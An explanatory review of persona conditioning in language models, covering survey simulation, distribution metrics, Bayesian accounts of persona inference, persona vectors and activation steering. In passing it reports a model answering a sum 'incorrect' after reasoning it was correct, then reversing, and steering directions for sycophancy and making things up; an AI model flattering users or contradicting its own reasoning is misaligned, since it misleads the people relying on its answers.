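# Persona conditioning in language models: how it narrows the output distribution and how it fails

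## What a persona prompt is and what it is used for

A persona prompt is text placed before a question to get a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. It can be one line ("You are a 45-year-old nurse") or a document as long as a novella. The prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Researchers call this persona conditioning. Social scientists, pollsters and companies use it to simulate people who would be slow or expensive to interview. AI developers use it to vary the text that models produce and to give assistants a character.

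Most researchers who study persona prompts want to know how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. Their results are hard to follow without some idea of how a language model produces an answer.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Software picks one piece at random, in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each answer is therefore one of many that the model could have produced. The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to a given prompt.

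For a multiple-choice question, the output distribution is one probability per option. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities directly from the model. Otherwise, they estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this for models with no persona, using 500 repetitions per question.

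A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. If option *i* has probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software samples from

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose three options have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 2 they become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%, and at 0.2 they become 97%, 3% and practically zero. A low temperature therefore makes results more repeatable but hides most of the spread. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, ran each of their prompts ten times at 0.2, and two of their three models gave almost the same answer every time. The answers from the third, GPT-5.4-mini, still varied, so temperature is not the only thing that affects repeatability.

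A model's stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text written by a vast number of different people. Post-training then uses instructions, examples and preferences to turn it into an assistant with one helpful and fairly even-tempered voice. Most customers want that voice, but it makes simulating a crowd harder. For this reason, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with base models in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. When they asked post-trained models for a life story, the replies were short and evasive.

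### One question, asked four ways

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A researcher who wanted a model to reproduce that result could put the question in at least four ways. The wordings below are illustrations, and the backstory is loosely adapted from one in Moon and colleagues' collection.

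| Kind of prompt | What comes before the question |
|---|---|
| No persona | Nothing |
| Demographic label | "You are a white woman under 30 who lives in Texas and finished high school." |
| Backstory | "I grew up just outside Houston. I had a job at the jail for a while, but I wanted hours that would suit a family, so I went to work for the county library…" (and on for several paragraphs) |
| Digital twin's record | "Question: How often do you attend religious services? Options: … Answer: Seldom. Question: Are you talkative? Options: … Answer: Disagree a little." (and hundreds more) |

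Without a persona, the model gives its default answer, which contains no information about any particular person. That makes it a useful baseline, because a persona prompt that does no better has added nothing.

A persona prompt can specify a demographic group in many ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 earlier papers and found nine common types of prompt, which combine three formats with three ways of signalling the group. The prompt may address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a woman, or present her traits as replies to an interviewer. The group may appear as a plain description, as a category with a value ("a person of gender female"), or only through a name such as Ms. Garcia.

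Some researchers add detail to the label. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes both a list of sex, age, education and income and a description of 120 to 150 words that a model writes from such data, with a name, hobbies, a job and a most memorable experience. The longer prompt reads much more like a description of a person, but the model invents everything in it beyond the original facts.

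A backstory is a first-person life narrative used in place of the list. Moon and colleagues generated about 10,000 of them by giving a base model an open-ended request to talk about itself. They did not specify the narrator's age or income beforehand. When a story left out such facts, they gave the model the story, asked each demographic question 40 times, and treated the answers as a probability distribution over possible traits. They then chose the stories that best matched the people in the survey they wanted to imitate. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) have since built a website around the method with 35,000 backstories.

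A digital twin differs from all of these because it is modeled on a real person. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics, which took each of them nearly two and a half hours. The twin's prompt is the text of that person's questionnaire, with each question, its options and the person's answer. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which uses these data, one person's record is about 128,000 characters long.

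Another way to build a twin is to have a model condense the same kind of record into a profile of the person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences, as Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) did in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, used half-hour interviews and added instructions for the twin to be messy, emotional and less rational than a language model tends to be. Even a thorough record leaves out most of a person's life, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) treats every twin as a lossy copy that should be close enough to the person to be useful.

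Expert roles are a fifth kind of persona prompt and have a different purpose. Someone who types "You are a lawyer" usually wants a better answer to a legal question, and isn't interested in what lawyers as a group think or how much they disagree. An expert role succeeds if the answer is right, so a narrow output distribution may be exactly what the user wants.

### What people use them for

Much of the research concerns simulated survey respondents. A model answers a questionnaire under one persona prompt after another, and the resulting set of respondents is called a "silicon sample". Political campaigns have an interest in the idea. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a party might reasonably use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but should not rely on them to decide whether to enter an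 alliance.

Pretesting is a more modest use. A social scientist can try a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying real ones. Yu and colleagues built their website for this purpose, and they state that it does not replace studies with human participants. Companies also pretest products and advertising this way. Deng and colleagues worked with a maker of building products and had digital twins of homeowners rank claims about draughty windows, rate direct mail and watch television commercials. The researchers could then compare each twin's reaction with the real homeowner's.

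Developers also use personas to generate varied training data. A model given the same request for a maths problem ten thousand times will often repeat itself, and an easy remedy is to attach a different persona to each request, such as a baker, a land surveyor or a retired sailor. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes a wider shift in the use of personas, from simulating users to shaping the models themselves, and warns that this shift makes any faulty assumptions behind the personas more consequential.

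Role-play covers games, companion apps and practice conversations, such as a trainee doctor talking to a difficult patient. Finally, a company can put a persona prompt before every conversation to give its assistant a character, such as a patient tutor or a brisk shop clerk. These two uses often have no human population to match, and consistency may matter more than variety.

### Measuring the spread of answers

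Researchers in this field often use three measures, which we can illustrate with the Pew result. If we leave out the 2% who gave none of the three answers and order the options from concerned to excited, the human distribution is 53%, 38% and 9%. We can compare it with two made-up simulations. One is narrow, with 80% concerned, 20% torn and nobody excited. The other reverses the human result, with 9% concerned, 38% torn and 53% excited.

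| Distribution (concerned / equal / excited) | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Wasserstein distance from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: 53 / 38 / 9 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Narrow simulation: 80 / 20 / 0 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Mirror image: 9 / 38 / 53 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 0.88 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, here with the options scored 1, 2 and 3. The narrow simulation's variance is a bit over a third of the human variance. Researchers often report this ratio, and a value below 1 means the simulated answers are less spread out than the real ones.

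Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how unpredictable an answer is. It is zero if everyone gives the same answer, and with three options it reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when each gets a third of the answers. Entropy does not depend on the order of the options. A population split evenly between "concerned" and "equal" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between "concerned" and "excited", although the second has four times the variance.

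The mirror image shows the weakness that variance and entropy share. It has every opinion backwards and still matches the human figures perfectly. Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, deals with this by comparing two distributions directly. Think of the probabilities as piles of sand on a line, and ask how much sand must move, and how far, to turn one set of piles into the other. To turn the narrow simulation into the human result, 27 points of probability must move one step from "concerned" to "equal", and then 9 points must move another step on to "excited". That is 0.27 + 0.09 = 0.36. In general, take $K$ ordered options, and let $P_k$ and $Q_k$ be the shares of the two distributions that fall in the first $k$ of them. Then

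$$W = |P_1 - Q_1| + |P_2 - Q_2| + \dots + |P_{K-1} - Q_{K-1}|$$

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, divide this by $K - 1$ so that the result always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the number of options. The narrow simulation would then score 0.18. Not everyone makes this adjustment, so it is worth checking before comparing numbers from different papers.

A model can nearly match the variance of human answers and still get their distribution wrong. Huang and Lee had models predict how 340 Americans would rate their agreement, on a five-point scale, that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini produced about a quarter of the human variance, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 1.64 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash came closer, with a variance ratio of 0.91 and almost the right average, but it gave the neutral answer for only 1% of respondents, when 26% had actually chosen it. The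 variance ratio doesn't reflect that error, and the Wasserstein distance of 0.38 reflects only some of it.

### Predicting a person and reproducing a population

People who call a simulation "accurate" may mean that it has individual fidelity, where the model answers as a particular person would, or population fidelity, where the answers, taken together, have the same spread as the population's. A model can improve at one without improving at the other.

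The Pew figures show why that does not follow. A model that predicts "more concerned" for every respondent is right about 53% of them, but its predictions show none of the country's disagreement. A model that assigns the three answers at random in the correct proportions matches the country's distribution of opinion, but it is right about only 43% of individuals on average ($0.53^2 + 0.38^2 + 0.09^2$), fewer than the first model.

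On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, Huang and Lee found that more formal prompts brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 into closer agreement with individuals, by their chosen measure, but moved its overall distribution further from the human one. The other two models did not show this trade-off. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes that researchers first tried to simulate only populations and turned to individuals later, so older and newer claims of success are often about different things.

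How closely a persona can match an individual is limited because people do not repeat their own answers exactly. Toubia and colleagues asked the same participants 88 of their questions twice and found 81.7% agreement between the two sets of answers, counting near misses as partly right. Their twins scored 71.7%, which is 88% of the human figure, but random guessing scored 59.2%. The twins therefore covered a little over half the distance between guessing and a person's own consistency.

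Population fidelity also comes in degrees. At the lowest level, a model gets only the average answer to each question roughly right. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and human averages across 133 survey items, from a model that did poorly on the spread of answers and on individuals. A model can also match the population's overall distribution exactly and still get the differences between groups wrong. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary models. One gives every group identical answers, one makes the groups differ too much, and one has the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong groups. This is possible because total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them, so an error in one part can cancel an error in the other.

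*Beyond the Mean* (2026) adds a test of whether simulated people reproduce the relations between variables. For example, if education correlates with trust in vaccines among real people, it should correlate about as strongly among simulated ones. This matters a lot to anyone studying why people hold their views, but may not matter to a pollster who only wants a national percentage.

### How persona prompts fail

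Different personas can give similar answers, which leaves a simulated population less varied than a human one (persona collapse). A simulation can also exaggerate the traits that people associate with a group (caricature) or lose the real differences of opinion within it (flattening). Minority views may be distorted or averaged away. Models can have trouble with incongruous personas, whose traits seldom occur together. For example, a model given the persona of a political liberal who favours higher military spending may answer as a typical liberal would. In tasks that have nothing to do with opinions, a persona prompt can weaken reasoning, cause factual errors or make the model fail to follow instructions.

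## How a persona prompt shifts and narrows the answers

The usual theory of how a persona prompt changes a model's probabilities starts from the base model's task, which is to predict text by many different writers. A model predicts the rest of a document better if it can tell from the first few lines what sort of person is writing. A persona prompt supplies those first lines artificially.

### Inferring who is writing

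Let $z$ be a kind of writer, $q$ the question, $P$ the persona prompt and $y$ an answer. On this account,

$$p(y \mid q, P) = \sum_z p(y \mid q, z)\, p(z \mid q, P)$$

The model's output distribution is a weighted average of the answers that different kinds of writers would give. Each weight is the probability of that kind of writer given the text so far, and the persona prompt changes the weights.

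Suppose a model has learned about only two kinds of people, and we ask whether the county should spend more on buses. Town dwellers say yes 80% of the time and farmers 30%. With no persona, the model weights them equally and says yes 55% of the time. If the prompt begins "You grew up on a dairy farm", the weights might shift to 10% for town dwellers and 90% for farmers, and the model would say yes 35% of the time, even though the persona doesn't mention buses.

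Bayes' rule gives the weights as $p(z \mid q, P) \propto p(q, P \mid z)\, p(z)$. Each kind of writer $z$ starts with a prior probability $p(z)$, which rises or falls according to how likely that writer is to produce the text in the prompt. Researchers call this "inference", but the term describes how the probabilities behave, and the model need not be doing anything like deliberate guessing.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a formula of this kind to explain how the language model GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without having been trained to do so. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", for example, it would complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues argued that to continue a long document, a model must infer what the document is about,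 and that the same ability lets it infer what a set of examples has in common. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from the others.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to people. He argued that a model predicting the next word can infer the likely author's properties, including beliefs and goals, and that these then influence what it generates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot to a player in 20 questions who never settles on a secret object and only makes sure that some object still fits all the answers so far. The chatbot keeps many possible roles open, and each turn of the conversation rules some out. A persona prompt rules out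 many at the start, but two runs of the same nurse prompt can still produce quite different nurses.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, extend the account to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. One value of $z$ in the formula would then have a very large weight before anyone adds a persona prompt.

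Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the theory on personas. Their prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which the model appeared to answer yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist would. If $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is everything else and $x$ is the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

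$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the model's starting inclination and the second is the evidence from the examples. As the evidence grows, the probability of answering in character should barely move at first, then climb steeply, then level off. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, behaved this way. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for cases left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

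A digital twin's record is also a list of questions and answers, so the same process may happen there. But real people are less consistent than a test persona whose answers all point the same way.

### Where the account is an idealisation

The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that each training document has a single underlying concept, that the model has learned the training distribution exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt appeared in training. None of these assumptions quite holds for real models, and the last is a particular problem for incongruous personas. If few people in the training text were liberals who wanted higher military spending, the model has few examples of that persona to draw on.

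Real models also learn from evidence more slowly than the theory implies. In theory, independent, equally informative examples should each add the same amount to the log odds. But to fit the data, Bigelow and colleagues had to let each further example count less than the one before. And $z$ is mainly a convenience, since *Role-Play with Large Language Models* explicitly does not claim that a model contains separate representations of the roles it might play.

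A short label like "You are a 45-year-old nurse" is also something people write in instructions and games, not how nurses introduce themselves, so the most probable writer of the text that follows may be somebody imagining a nurse. This is one argument for the first-person backstories of Moon and colleagues, which look more like something the person might have written.

The account fits post-trained models less well than base models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback were consistently worse at predicting text than the base models they came from, and further training on prediction did not fully close the gap. A model that tracks the distribution of human writing less closely cannot be relied on to give each kind of writer the right weight or the right answers.

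Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their theory is. In one case they discuss, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that the sum was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself. Few human writers would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a coherent character. They may be right, but a theory that can explain inhuman behaviour as a failed portrayal is hard to refute.

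### Narrower on average

Learning who is answering should usually make the answer easier to predict. Information theory makes this precise. Let $H(Y)$ be the entropy of the answers when we know nothing about the person, and $H(Y \mid P)$ the average entropy once we know the persona, with each persona weighted by how common it is. Then

$$H(Y \mid P) \le H(Y)$$

The inequality holds on average over personas, so a single persona can still raise the entropy. Suppose a model says yes 95% of the time, which is an entropy of 0.29 bits. Told to answer as an undecided voter, it might say yes half the time, which is 1 bit. But if one voter in ten is undecided and the others always say yes, the population still says yes 95% of the time. The average entropy given the persona is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 bits, which is below the original 0.29.

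The rule also assumes that the model's answers without a persona are a blend of its answers with each persona, which is often false. It might be roughly true of a base model. But a post-trained model with no persona prompt answers as the Assistant, and those answers need not be an average of the answers it gives under different personas. If the Assistant nearly always says yes, while the answers under most personas are split between yes and no, persona prompts will increase the entropy even on average.

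Some narrowing is desirable, because real nurses differ from the general public. It becomes a problem when the model narrows the answers more than the information in the prompt justifies. Entropy alone can't show this, so we need to look at how disagreement within a population divides up.

### Disagreement within groups and between them

The law of total variance is the formula for this split. If $G$ is the group a person belongs to,

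$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G])}_{\text{between groups}}$$

The first part is the average variance within the groups, and the second is the variance of the groups' averages. For a yes-or-no question scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, a group in which a share $p$ says yes has variance $p(1-p)$.

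Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size say yes. Overall, 60% say yes, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variances within the groups are 0.21 and 0.25, which average 0.23. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall mean, so the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The table compares these people with three invented models.

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Total variance | Within groups | Between groups |
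|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% | 0.240 | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| Exaggerating model | 95% | 20% | 0.244 | 0.104 | 0.141 |
| Erasing model | 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Over-narrow model | 95% | 75% | 0.128 | 0.118 | 0.010 |

About 96% of the human variance lies within the groups, so knowing which group somebody belongs to reveals very little about their answer, despite the sizeable gap of 20 percentage points between the groups.

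A model's answers are over-narrow if their within-group variance is smaller than the human one, so that members of a group agree too much. The answers exaggerate group differences if their between-group variance is too large, and erase them if it is too small. Erased differences are one way that persona collapse can show up in survey data.

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and also understate the differences within them. The exaggerating model has 14 times the human variance between groups and less than half the human variance within them. This combination is common on yes-or-no questions, because pushing a group's average towards 0% or 100% leaves less room for disagreement. With more answer options, a model could get a group's average right and still make its members too alike.

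Measuring only the total variance would miss the exaggerating and erasing models. The over-narrow model overstates support by 25 points in both groups, so measuring only the gap between the groups would miss it.

### How much a single trait moves an answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the shift caused by one trait at a time. They gave models a question with two options, A and B, under two prompts that differed in a single statement, such as a higher or lower tolerance for risk. For each prompt they computed the log odds of the answer,

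$$\ell(q, P) = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, P)}{p(B \mid q, P)}$$

and defined the persona effect as the difference, $\ell(q, P_1) - \ell(q, P_2)$. If a risk-taker picks A 80% of the time and a cautious person 60%, the log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the effect is 0.98. Log odds allow for the fact that probabilities near 0% or 100% have little room to move. On this scale a change from 95% to 99% (1.65) is bigger than a change from 50% to 80% (1.39).

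The team tested 57 attributes, from age and country to sleep quality and hobbies, using 287 short statements. They used seven open models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The questions covered opinions, choices between activities, and judgements about other people's behaviour. The team fitted its formulas to 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

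Post-training changed the strength of persona effects unevenly, rather than multiplying them all by the same factor. The average strength of the effects after post-training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times that in the base model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender shrank for all three types of question.

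A separate factor for each combination predicted the new questions better than a single factor in six of the seven pairs. The improvement was statistically significant only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and only OLMo-3 passed every further check. It was also small, with the typical error in OLMo-3 falling about 4%, from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. A single factor is therefore a fair first approximation, though it hides differences that matter when studying a particular attribute, such as gender.

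Most of the unevenness seems to arise during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, direct preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Zhou and colleagues could follow three models through both stages. Compared with assuming no change, using a single factor left 63% to 97% of the error during fine-tuning, but only 22% to 31% during preference optimization.

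### Why the effects don't carry over

Zhou and colleagues tested whether persona effects measured in one model could predict those in another. For all 42 ordered pairings of their seven model pairs, they took the uneven pattern of strengthening and weakening from one pair, adjusted its overall strength to suit the other, and predicted the effects there. The borrowed pattern did worse than a single factor in 40 of the 42 cases, significantly so in 29. With a more flexible adjustment, it no longer did worse but offered almost no benefit.

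Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict one post-trained model's persona effects directly from another's. After rescaling, the other model's effects accounted for a median of 47% of the squared size of the effects, compared with 62% to 79% for each model's own base version. The one clear exception was between two models that share a base, and only in one direction. They did not establish why transfer is so poor. Developers use different example answers in fine-tuning, which seems a likely reason given how uneven that stage is.

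Even within a single model, the effects measured with one prompt wording did not fully carry over to another. The original prompt gave a persona and a situation and asked "Which option would you choose?" The new one described the respondent in the third person and asked for the respondent's selection. In all six models tested, fresh measurements predicted answers to the reworded prompt better than the old measurements did. In Qwen3, the old effects accounted for only 28% of the squared size of the new ones, but for 81% after rescaling by a single factor, so the rewording had mostly changed the strength of the effects in that model. In four of the six models, rescaling by a single factor did significantly worse than measuring the attributes again.

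Some changes were less disruptive. Replacing only the worked examples in the prompt often left the old pattern useful. Changing the persona's country did too, in all five models tested, although every prompt was in English.

These differences are easy to miss in the raw correlations. The patterns of strengthening under the old and new prompts correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of the average strengthening that all attributes shared. With that average removed, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

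A trait also loses most of its influence when it is part of a detailed profile. Zhou and colleagues inserted or replaced a single trait in full synthetic profiles, some of them several thousand tokens long. In base models, the trait had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone, so a trait's effect in a one-line prompt is a poor guide to its effect in a detailed persona. One possible explanation, from the inference account, is that a long profile already establishes what kind of person is answering, so one more line changes little. But the length of the prompt or the position of the line could also produce this result, and the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

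### A responsive model can be a worse match for people

A model is no use for simulating groups if personas barely change its answers, but a more responsive model does not always match human answers better. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of eight models using OpinionQA, a collection of US survey answers. For every model, the version most responsive to personas was a post-trained one. In six of the eight, that version matched human answers less well than the version they would have chosen for its fit to those answers. One comparison was inconclusive, and in Qwen3.5 the more responsive version was also the better match.

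They measured the mismatch in nats of cross-entropy, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the answers people chose. A model that always gives each option 50% on a two-option question scores 0.69 nats. If 60% of a group says yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 60% scores 0.67, while one that gives it 99% scores 1.85, even though yes is the more popular answer.

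Across eleven ways of dividing up the population, choosing the more responsive version of Qwen2.5 added 1.41 nats of loss, making its total loss more than twice that of a coin toss. The extra loss appears to come from overconfidence, as the model gives near-certain answers for groups that are divided. Temperature calibration, which softens the probabilities to fit human data, removed almost all of it.

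Softening the probabilities doesn't change which group a model rates as more likely to say yes, and the models often got that wrong too. The team picked out 141 clear differences between groups in one half of the human respondents, and the other half showed a difference in the same direction 95% of the time. Post-trained models got the direction right 57% to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Base models did about as badly, at 54% to 70%, so post-training isn't the main cause of these errors.

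The more responsive version was always a post-trained one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of responsiveness on fit from other effects of post-training. Even so, the results show that responsiveness is an unreliable basis for choosing a model.

### Directions inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from prompts and answers. Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. We can think of a layer's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space track character traits.

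In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions, which they called persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

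$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model is writing, or weaken it by subtracting one. They call this steering. Another team made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and found that they could combine them by simple arithmetic.

Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Chen's team that instructions in the prompt, examples in the prompt and further training all shifted the model along the same persona vectors, for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. This suggests that a persona prompt has an effect similar to that of training, but temporary.

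Bigelow and colleagues connected these directions to the inference account. In their formula, examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the prior, $p(c)$. The two effects add in log odds, so steering towards a persona reduces the number of examples needed to bring it out, and a small change in either one can cause a large change in the answers near the steep part of the curve.

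### The pull of the default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. An AI judge removed responses that weren't sufficiently in character. Averaging the model's activations over the remaining responses gave a vector for each role.

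The team then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation, which is very few for so many characters. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' default voice was only 3% of the way in from the professional end. It was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions.

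Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the model's default activations minus its average activations when fully playing other roles, which points in much the same direction. The axis appears to predate post-training. When the researchers pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models' descriptions of themselves more often mentioned supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. This fits the claim that post-training selects and refines a character that was already available.

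Post-trained models often take on a role only partly. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, the answer changed to being born in São Paulo. They tested 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, because models tended to play these while still identifying as an AI. Personas in surveys may have the same problem, since many are ordinary working people, but the study did not test survey respondents.

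A model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation, depending mostly on the user's latest message and much less on the model's previous position. Practical requests and technical questions kept it near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions and questions about its own nature moved it away. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default character. Their conversations involved no persona prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about simulated respondents. Still, a businesslike multiple-choice questionnaire looks more like the messages that kept the model near the Assistant end.

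As a rough illustration of how this pull would affect a survey, suppose the Assistant says yes 90% of the time and keeps 40% of the weight under every persona. The two groups from the earlier example, which say yes 70% and 50% of the time, would then come out at 78% and 66%. Both would move toward the Assistant's opinion, and the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 12, reducing the between-group variance from 0.01 to 0.0036.

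That explanation must be incomplete, because Zhou and colleagues found that post-training can make persona effects several times stronger. A post-trained model may treat the persona as an instruction and exaggerate it, while still answering as an assistant where the instruction doesn't specify how to answer. This would explain both results, but neither team tested it.

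## From demographic labels to life stories: what added detail buys

A model given a short persona may still answer largely as its default character. One remedy is to give it more detail about the person, and researchers have tried descriptions ranging from a list of demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview. People who provide these details usually have to be paid, and longer prompts take more computing, so it matters how much each addition improves the answers.

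### Demographic labels

*Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, did much to raise the hope that a short description might be enough. They gave GPT-3 the profiles of people who had taken part in US election surveys and had it predict how each would vote. For some surveys and groups, the simulated answers came close to the real ones. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for a model's ability to reproduce the patterns of opinion in different parts of a population.

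Vote choice was a fairly easy test, though. The profiles in this research include party and ideology, as Kumagae and Kaneko note in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), and anyone who knows that a person is a conservative Republican can usually guess the vote from that alone.

In the same year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues set a harder test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using Wasserstein distance to compare models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of different US demographic groups. They also checked whether telling a model to answer as a member of a group closed the gap with that group. They tried three prompts: a list of questions and answers about the person, a short biography in the first person ("I am a Republican"), and the same biography in the second person. The prompts helped somewhat, but a substantial gap remained.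 Researchers still use these prompts as baselines, including Kang, Moon and colleagues in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025).

Both studies used models that are now very old. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, comparing prompts that differed only in whether they included a persona. They took US respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, religious and political attitudes, and chose 31 of its questions. Each persona gave up to eight facts about a respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. For each of more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question, two small open models answered once with the persona and once without it.

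The personas made almost no difference overall. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's real answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Neither change was statistically significant, and random guessing would have scored 27.3%. Accuracy on most individual questions also barely changed, though it changed a lot on a few. For example, both models gave more exact matches on the question about confidence in the United Nations when they had a persona.

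The biggest shifts tended to be in small groups, where they are hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B's score rose by six points for the four farm owners and fell by almost three points for the 27 Buddhists. The experiment also used only one prompt format and one answer per question, from models that were weak even by the standards of early 2026. On its own, it might show only that weak models make poor use of personas.

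A much stronger model doesn't do much better. Park, Zou and colleagues studied 1,052 Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and have since rerun their simulations on Claude Opus 5.5. Given only a person's demographics, Claude picked that person's actual answer to 60.4% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Always choosing the sample's most popular answer to each question would have scored 59.3%.

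Kumagae and Kaneko found a similar pattern for whole populations. They tested six fairly recent models on two US surveys. In their main tests, every model covered the range of real respondents less well than a program that chose the answer to each question independently, in proportion to how often people gave it.

Part of the explanation is that people in the same group disagree so much. How much they disagree varies by question, and *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this as a reason persona prompts work on some survey questions and not others. If 95% of people give the same answer, a persona can improve only slightly on guessing the majority answer, and it could make the prediction much worse. If people are evenly split, a persona could help a lot, provided it includes a detail related to how they answer.

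Age and income may be the wrong details to include in a persona. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), personas describing people's values gave smaller errors on most questions than an instruction to answer as someone from a given country.

### Backstories

In Anthology, the backstory method of Moon and colleagues, a base model first writes life stories. The researchers then estimate how likely each narrator is to have each demographic trait, and use these estimates to match the stories to real respondents.

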